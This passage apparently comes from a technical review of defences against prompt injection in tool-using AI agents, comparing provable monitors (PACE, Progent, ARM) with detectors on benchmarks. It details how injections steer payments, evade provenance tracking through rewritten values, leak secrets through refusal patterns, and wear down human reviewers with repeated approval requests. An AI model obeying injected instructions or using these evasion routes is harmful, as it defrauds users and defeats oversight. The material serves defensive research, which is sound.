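The idea of a fence comes from research on processors, which can leak secrets when they run instructions ahead of time. In a processor, the fence can go just before the instruction that would leak. But an injection contains its own leaking instruction, which could run at any point after the agent reads it, so the fence has to be in place by the time of the read.

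The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary agent, in which the model chooses every call. Developers usually attach wrappers to this kind of agent. It has no fixed plan, and its model writes the arguments of every later call. An injection can therefore change a call the agent was already going to make, and doesn't need to add one. In STEERED, the email changes the payee of the payment the user requested.

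The argument for refusing every sink does cover such agents, since it doesn't need a plan, but the rule withdraws all the sinks. Under Dongol's theorem, a plan can keep using tools that injections can't call, but in an ordinary agent, nothing limits which tools an injection can lead the model to call. The strict rule also protects payments, whereas relative security concerns only leaks.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

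A wrapper can ask the user before allowing a sink call, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. Dongol considers an agent that reads an email, asks the user to approve a reply and then sends it. In one version, the approval permits the next use of `send`, whatever its contents. An injected call can use up that approval first by sending private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply.

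In the version described earlier, the user approves the exact reply. Dongol proves this version secure against injected `send` calls, apart from the timing leak, provided the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

For payments, this is the difference between "Allow one payment?" and "Pay Dana 40 euros?" A wrapper can use exact approval with an ordinary agent too. It should display the arguments of the actual call, not the model's description of it, and run only that call. This guarantees that no payment goes out unless the user approved its payee and amount. The user can still approve a bad payment, for example because of a forged invoice in NEEDED.

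### PACE's theorems

The PACE paper proves several results about a wrapper that works with ordinary agents. One concerns the shortcut of inspecting a tool before installing it and not checking its calls afterward. Li and colleagues imagine an email skill that contains code for sending a message and written instructions that tell the model how to compose it. Two versions of the skill have identical code, but the harmless one uses a fixed template, while the malicious one tells the model to copy a password into the message.

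If a review gives both versions the same verdict, a rule that decides from the verdict alone must treat them alike. Removing the check would let the malicious version leak the password, so to be sound, the rule must keep the check for both, even though one is harmless.

The theorem doesn't apply to a review that distinguishes the two versions, or to a tool whose code and inputs can be shown not to depend on any secret. But a language model usually writes the inputs, and auditing the `send_email` code doesn't show what the model will put in the message.

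PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs. It keeps a graph with arrows from arguments to calls and from calls to their results. If a path leads from an untrusted or protected value to a dangerous effect, PACE looks for a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. The permission check described earlier runs separately.

Li and colleagues prove that no such path remains in the graph once the software makes the cut. They can conclude that the real flow of data has stopped only if every link in that flow appears in the graph before the call runs, the labels are complete, the block takes effect, and nothing relevant changes between the check and the call.

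REWRITTEN fails the condition about links because PACE records the converted account number as a new value, so the graph has no path to cut. Only the permission check can then stop the payment. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude strings that the model has recomposed, and they don't claim noninterference.

### The certified and the tested versions of PACE

The proofs about paths apply fully to a version called PACE-C, while all the experiments used PACE-P. The two differ in what happens after a check:

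| Situation | PACE-C, certified | PACE-P, tested |
|---|---|---|
| The path check blocks a call that the user's request permits | The call stays blocked | The software can let the call run |
| The software changes a call's arguments | It checks the effects of the changed call | It can run some repaired calls without a new check |
| The tool's description marks a call as reversible, with no outgoing data or lasting effects | Both checks apply | The call can run even without permission or over budget |

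Letting a blocked call run restores the path the software had just cut, so the result about paths no longer covers that call. This seems to have been common in the tests. In the experiment that switched PACE's parts on and off, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues say the agent regained its ability to complete tasks because PACE-P let permitted calls run after the path check had blocked them.

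The experiments therefore don't show how useful PACE-C would be, and it would probably block much more. PACE-P keeps a narrower guarantee. If the permissions and effect labels are right and every call passes through the software, an irreversible or outward action that exceeds the user's request can run only through a repair the developer defined in advance.

### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal gives the model information that an injection can exploit. Chinaei describes an agent that tries to read a protected password file. The monitor denies permission, so the agent receives none of the file's contents. But the reply differs from "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent can then email that fact to the attacker. Chinaei calls this causality laundering.

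An attacker can learn more by repeating the probe. Ten attempts can produce up to 1,024 patterns of allowed and refused calls, which may be enough to map part of a system's access rules. The agent can also disguise the pattern, for example by using a calculator to turn it into a number before sending it. Tracking that starts only from successful tool results misses all this because the refused calls returned no data to label.

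Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal and links it to the next tool call, which it then blocks. The link is a guess, based on timing, that the refusal influenced that call. ARM can therefore block a harmless call and miss a leak that comes several steps later. The printed algorithm also records the new refusal and links it to the following call, so a single refusal could set off a chain of them, although the paper describes only the immediately following call as affected.

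ARM stopped a causality-laundering attack that a simpler monitor allowed, in a test of three hand-built scenarios where no language model chose the calls. The test confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real agents leak information this way or how many harmless calls ARM would block.

The strict rule largely avoids this problem. Its refusals depend only on the tool's name and on whether the agent has called a source, so they reveal nothing about files or contacts. Under trusted matching, a refusal can reveal that a name isn't in the contact list, and the agent can pass this on through a permitted payment. Returning the same message for every refusal hides the reason but not the refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PACE has this channel but don't prove a limit on how much it can leak.

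Some attackers can see refusals directly, for instance in a public log. Dongol analyses an agent whose monitor blocks every message computed from private notes. The agent is secure if the log records only which tool the monitor refused, but if the log also records the arguments, it can reveal the blocked text.

### How to word the claim

*APEX* (2026) gives a good example of a qualified claim. Its system turns the user's task into a fixed contract before the agent reads untrusted content, then checks each proposed action against that contract. The paper claims that this check rejects every unauthorised action or argument, provided that the contract matches the task, the records of tool results are accurate, and the system picks the right value when the contract leaves several candidates. The paper excludes one kind of harm from this claim. If the user authorises a reply based on an email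 thread, an attacker may still control what the reply says.

Stating the assumption about candidates openly shows buyers where the guarantee depends on a model's choice. Fixed code limits that choice to values from permitted sources, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

For a wrapper that uses the strict rule, a truthful claim could read:

List A contains the tools that can return content outsiders can write, and list B contains the tools that can send data out or change anything. After the agent calls any tool on list A, the wrapper refuses every tool on list B until a new session starts. Content from list A therefore cannot affect which list B calls run. This guarantee assumes that both lists are complete, that every tool call passes through the wrapper, and that each session starts without untrusted text.

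If the wrapper allows some payments after the read, the claim has to change:

After the agent reads untrusted content, the wrapper allows at most two payments, each to a saved contact and for an amount stated in the user's request. An attacker may still choose which of the permitted payments the agent makes, or prevent them.

This version needs the same assumptions, plus a contact list that only the user can edit. By contrast, the following is an overclaim:

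> Our guardrail tracks every data flow through your agent and stops prompt injection. It blocked 100% of attacks on AgentDojo.

The wrapper has no access to the data flows inside the model, and it doesn't stop the model from following an injected instruction when writing a summary. The AgentDojo figure may be accurate, but it describes one set of attacks. A developer can report it separately and state the number of cases and whether the attackers knew about the defence.

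A truthful description should also name the harms that remain possible:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Transformed flows, if the wrapper uses untrusted matching | The model converts an account number from words to digits, and the search finds no match. |
| Steering, if any sinks stay available | The money goes to Milan instead of Dana, although both are saved contacts. |
| Harmful text shown to the user | The summary gives a false account number for Dana, and the user types it into a new request, which the wrapper trusts. |
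| Mislabelled sources | The developer marks a shared calendar as trusted, and an outsider's invitation contains an injection. |
| Side channels | An attacker learns a secret from the timing of a message, a refusal in a log or the address of a page the agent requests. |

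## How do the two approaches compare under the same attacks, and what does combining them add?

Researchers compare the two kinds of defence by giving them the same tasks and attacks and checking what the agent did, because a soundness claim can't be compared directly with a detector's error rate. The defences on the tracking side of these tests are monitors, which are code that checks each tool call against fixed rules. Most of the rules concern what the user's request permits, and only some concern where data came from.

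### A monitor and a detector on the same 13 tasks

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote 13 tasks and 12 tools, with the tools ranging from reading email to changing settings on industrial equipment. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. They tested each defence in 156 attacked runs per model and used another 78 runs without attacks to measure how much ordinary work the agent completed. A program independent of every defence judged whether any call that ran went beyond the user's request.

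The detector was the agent's own model, prompted to classify text. The researchers combined it with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. They also built four monitors of increasing strictness. The simplest allows a fixed list of tools, and two others also check arguments, one naively and one more carefully. The strictest, the task-bound monitor, permits only the actions the task needs and restricts where confidential data may go. For the request to pay Dana, this monitor would allow no payment except 40 euros to her account.

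| Defence | 1.5B model: attacks that succeeded | 1.5B model: tasks completed | 7B model: attacks that succeeded | 7B model: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
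| Naive argument checks | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 71% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

The monitor did better on the smaller model, and the detector did better on the larger one. The smaller model carried out the attacker's goal in 1.3% of runs with the monitor and 10% with the detector, although it proposed the attacker's call in 12% of runs with the detector. The monitor also raised the smaller model's completion rate from 50% to 71%. Without a monitor, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs even when not under attack, and blocking those calls helped it finish.

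All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor came from one task, in which the agent writes a report on a pressure reading. The monitor permitted the call because the user had asked for the report, but the injection made the model write something false in it. Twelve of the 14 were against the larger model, which would be every run of this task if the 156 runs were spread evenly over the tasks. A detector can stop such an attack because it looks for the injected instruction, whatever action that instruction requests.

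The monitor's 7.7% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and could have doubled if two of the 13 tasks had been such reports. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's success on the other tasks is partly built into the test, because its permissions match the judging program's definition of an authorised action. In practice, somebody has to work out those permissions from the user's words.

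The detector's perfect score on the larger model also calls for caution, because the attacks were written in advance and did not adapt to the detector. Even with no successes in 156 runs, the true success rate for these attacks could be up to about 2%. Aljumaily and colleagues also estimated the success rate over ten independent attempts if the attacker chose the best of the fixed attack styles. On the smaller model, it would rise to 38% against the detector and 8% against the monitor. On the larger model, the figures would stay at 0% and 8%.

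### Why the quality of a monitor's code matters

A monitor can have the right policy but enforce it badly. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of calls that would achieve an attacker's goal and passed them directly to each monitor, without a model. The variants disguise a forbidden argument, for example by adding a second recipient to a permitted one, using a path that leads outside an allowed folder, or appending another command to a shell call.

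| Monitor | Variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 |
| Naive argument checks | 18 |
| Careful argument checks | 6 |
| Task-bound monitor | 1 |

The careful checks stopped two-thirds of the variants that the naive ones allowed, but in the runs with real models the two performed almost identically, at 10% and 9% on one model and 21% and 22% on the other. The models used the attacker's arguments in their plain form, so these runs did not test how the checks handle disguised arguments. A simulated attacker who tried different disguises succeeded 84.6% of the time against the naive checks and 30.8% of the time against the careful ones.

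### Progent's rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that developers can add to existing agents. It keeps a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request before the agent starts. For the running example, they might be:

```
allow read_email    when date = "today"
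allow find_contact  when name = "Dana"
allow pay           when amount = 40
```

The request doesn't contain Dana's account number, so the rule for `pay` can't specify the account at first. As the agent works, the language model can propose new rules based on what the tools return. Once the agent has looked up Dana, for instance, the model can propose adding her account number to the rule for `pay`.

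Tool results may contain injections, so Progent doesn't accept these proposals automatically in every case. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that settles questions in formal logic, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies the new policy P′ if it allows only calls that the old policy allowed. Otherwise, the new policy needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the rules.

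This guarantee covers only the size of the set, not the origin of what is in it. In the example, the first version of the rule for `pay` already allows 40 euros to go to any account. If the agent opens the emails before it looks up Dana, an injected account number passes the check. An email could also lead the rule-writing model to restrict `pay` to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing. Looking up Dana first prevents this. A provenance check would prevent it in either order, because the attacker's number comes from an email, but Progent doesn't track where arguments come from.

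Developers can build Progent into the agent with a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's model and tool connections through a proxy without changing the agent. The proxy can't check built-in tools that bypass those connections.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. This test imitated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion of the rules. When the initial rules were left unchanged, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, and only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions.

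### Testing Progent again on a weaker model

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the model that writes the rules. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with all the injections for that suite, and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presents the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step. It targets the rule-writing model because the solver and the rule check can't be persuaded.

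| Suite | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Tasks completed under attack: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

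The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They describe the test as a single weak attack on a weak model and say the low success rate may reflect the attack as much as the defence. They all work for LaunchSafe, which develops agent security tools on the same principle, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

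The workspace results can't show whether Progent stops injections, because the agent ignored them even without a defence. In the other two suites, attack success fell from about 39% to 6%, or 4% with the adaptive attack. Useful work fell much more than Shi and colleagues had found with GPT-4o, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes poorer rules, but the test didn't compare rule-writing models.

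### How much does provenance add to permissions?

Li and colleagues tested PACE, the wrapper that checks both the origins of arguments and the permissions in the user's request, on eight benchmarks with three models. Across 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. In the other three, a competitor had a lower rate but completed much less work, in one case none. On ASB, a benchmark covering ten kinds of agent, the success rate of the most successful type of attack fell from 74–89% without a defence to 0.4–10.5% with PACE.

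The count of 62 is less informative than it looks because some of the competitors' figures are hard to believe. On AgentDojo with Qwen, the paper reports a best attack success rate of 48% with no defence, 98% with spotlighting and 99.5% with a detector. A filter that only removes suspicious text shouldn't double the success of attacks, so the defended and undefended runs may have differed in some other way. Progent's rate is 3% or less with Qwen but between 35% and 69% with the other two models. Five of CaMeL's figures on one benchmark are identical to five for an unrelated defence on another, which looks like a copying error. PACE's own rates include 0.05% and 0.06% on AgentDyn, although a single success in 560 cases would be 0.18%.

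The experiment that switches PACE's parts on and off is more useful because it compares versions of the same software on the same 1,167 cases. Besides the origin check and the permission check, PACE has a third part called boundary adaptation, which Li and colleagues credit with preventing indiscriminate refusals. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, the agent refused 99.3% of the time with the permission check alone and 1.6% of the time with boundary adaptation added.

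The contribution of provenance is the difference between the version that lacks only the origin check and the full system:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without origins | Attacks that succeeded, full PACE | Tasks completed, without origins | Tasks completed, full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0% | 0% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn | 0% | 0% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
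| WASP, plain text | 8.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| WASP, web addresses | 16.7% | 0% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

(WASP has one completion figure for both kinds of attack.) Only WASP shows a security benefit, and its results imply that the origin check prevented three attacks in 24 cases. With no defence, two attacks succeeded in the same cases, so a difference of three could easily be chance. Li and colleagues credit most of the security gain to permissions and say that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own.

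Provenance can still be useful despite this. The tested version lets the permission check overrule the origin check, so a block based on provenance often has no effect. The benchmarks also contain many attacks that attempt actions the user never requested, and permissions are enough to stop those. Provenance matters most when the request leaves a value unspecified, such as the account number in the Progent example. A benchmark for provenance would need many such requests, including some in which the missing value legitimately comes from an outsider.

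*AGATE* (2026) presents a newer defence that combines permissions with provenance, and tests it on 153 records of attack chains. The defence has difficulty with rewritten parameters (the REWRITTEN case) and legitimate reuse of outside text (the NEEDED case), which the paper identifies as problems for checks that rely on content.

### Adding a detector to a monitor

Suppose a benchmark has n attacks. For attack i, let pᵢ be the probability that the model proposes the attacker's call, and let aᵢ be 1 if the monitor allows that call and 0 if it doesn't. The average success rate is then

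(1/n) Σ pᵢaᵢ

A detector or a better-trained model lowers the values of pᵢ, and a stricter monitor sets more of the aᵢ to 0. If an attacker learns to make the model comply every time, each pᵢ rises to 1 and the rate reaches its upper limit, which is the share of attacks that the monitor allows. A detector can make that limit harder to reach but can't lower it.

The runs with real models fit this description. For the 7B model, adding spotlighting and the detector to the task-bound monitor lowered attack success from 7.7% to 0% with no measurable drop in completed tasks. For the 1.5B model, which is a poor detector, the same addition lowered attack success from 1.3% to 0% but cut completed tasks from 71% to 44%.

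Shi and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining Progent with models that already resist injection. On AgentDojo, adding Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections.

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated the combination with a hypothetical model in place of Qwen. Adding spotlighting and a detector to the monitor reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt from 3.9% to 0.3% and lowered the share of completed tasks from 98% to 93%. The attack success rate stayed at about 8% when the attacker had 25 attempts, and at 23.1%, or three of the 13 tasks, when the model was fully compromised.

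The worst case stays the same because the simulation defines a compromised model as one that always obeys the attacker, whatever the prompt or detector does. The simulation also assumes that detectors weaken with each attempt, so every detector-based defence without a monitor reached 100% after 25 attempts.

The researchers' measurements cast doubt on parts of this simulation. It places attacks on a single scale of strength, but the 1.5B model obeyed one style of injection half the time and a supposedly stronger one only 4% of the time. When the researchers used measured obedience rates instead of assumed ones, and assumed the detector had a fixed 60% chance of catching each attack, its failure rate after ten attempts fell from 99.8% to 86.5%. The detector's perfect score on the 7B model also contradicts the assumption that the detector weakens, but that score comes from fixed attacks and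 doesn't show how the detector would fare against someone who optimises against it. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest that some weakening is realistic.

### Human review and approval budgets

The monitor permits the false pressure report, but a person might question it. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated two ways of deciding when to ask a person. They gave each tool a severity, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing equipment settings, and counted sending out confidential data as 10. They measured harm as the worst severity the attacker achieved in each run, averaged over the runs.

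Asking the user to approve only severe actions added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every unauthorised one. A rule based on taint was more useful. It requires approval even for a call of severity 3 once the agent has read untrusted content. Against a compromised model, this rule reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and the success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. The simulated user had to answer an average of 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

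No people took part. The simulated reviewer catches a bad call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of approvals per harmless task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same run. With L = 0.57 and k = 0, the reviewer misses about 25% of bad calls. After ten earlier requests, the figure is about 64%. The formula makes fatigue harmful by assumption, so the simulation can't show how tired real users become or how much worse they judge.

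Review without a monitor failed completely in the simulation, because a compromised model can keep asking. This result needs little from the fatigue formula. If a reviewer always misses 10% of bad requests, the chance of at least one mistake in 25 requests is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

With both fatigue and the effect of repeated requests switched off, the simulation gave 92.6%.

An approval budget limits this by refusing all further requests in a run once the user has answered a set number:

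| Approvals allowed per run | Severe actions, review without a monitor | Tasks completed, review without a monitor | Average harm, monitor with taint-triggered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0.24 |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% | 0.24 |

Without the monitor, even a budget of one approval per run leaves a severe action in about one run in six. With the monitor, the user decides only about calls that are already within the task, so a mistake does less damage. An injection can use up the budget before the call the user wanted, as it can with a limit on payments, but the simulation leaves this out.

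The simulation also assumes the results of taint tracking, marking an attacked run as tainted 95% of the time without following any data. When the researchers lowered that share to 40%, harm rose to about 0.5, and with no taint tracking it returned to 0.69, the level with the monitor alone. Losing taint tracking mattered more with a weaker monitor. When users had to approve only actions of severity 10 and calls in tainted runs, severe actions rose from 1.5% to 7.7% of runs once taint tracking failed. A developer who relaxes one check because they rely on another therefore loses the protection of both if the second fails.

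### What an adaptive test of a monitor has to try

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt, but not CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet run a standard, independent test of monitors of this kind with attackers who know the defence; their own experiment is a small step toward one.

In the adaptive search described earlier, none of the 30 attacks on PACE succeeded, but all of them had goals that fail the check on the user's authority. Of AgentDojo's 629 pairs of tasks and goals, 375 fail this check. In the other 254, an attacker might succeed without exceeding the user's request, although some of these could still fail another of PACE's checks. The search also left out the banking suite.

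The agent proposed the attacker's exact call in only 14 of the 30 pairs, and PACE blocked it all 157 times. In the other 16 pairs, the search never found an attack that made the model propose the call, so the result there is better evidence about the model and the search than about the monitor. The search was limited to 50 attempts per pair, and the same model wrote the new attacks and ran the agent.

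An attacker who knows that a monitor's rules are fixed has no reason to keep proposing forbidden calls. Narisetty and colleagues want a proper test to include wording optimised against the monitor, text planted in places labelled as trusted, messages that get the user to approve a bad action, and attempts to learn secrets from what the monitor allows and refuses. They also ask testers to report how much work the agent completes and how often it requests approval.

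### Why an attack rate can't replace a proof

An attack success rate applies to one model, one policy and one set of attacks. It can be low because the defence is good, because the model doesn't follow the injected instructions, as in the workspace suite, or because the attacks never reach the weak part of the code, as with the naive argument checks. Running the same attacks more often makes the estimate more precise but doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

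A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether those assumptions hold or how much harm the permitted actions can do. The false pressure report can still occur when the agent is proven to make only permitted calls. Missing rules are more dangerous. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a task-bound monitor in which each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm under a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62.

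Tests remain useful for a monitor with a proof, because if a call that the proof excludes runs even once, either the code is wrong or an assumption is false. A detector's designers, by contrast, expect some misses, and one more changes the estimated miss rate only slightly. Testers of a monitor should therefore record which calls ran as well as how many attacks succeeded. In the runs with the two Qwen models, all 14 successes against the task-bound monitor used a call that its rules allowed.
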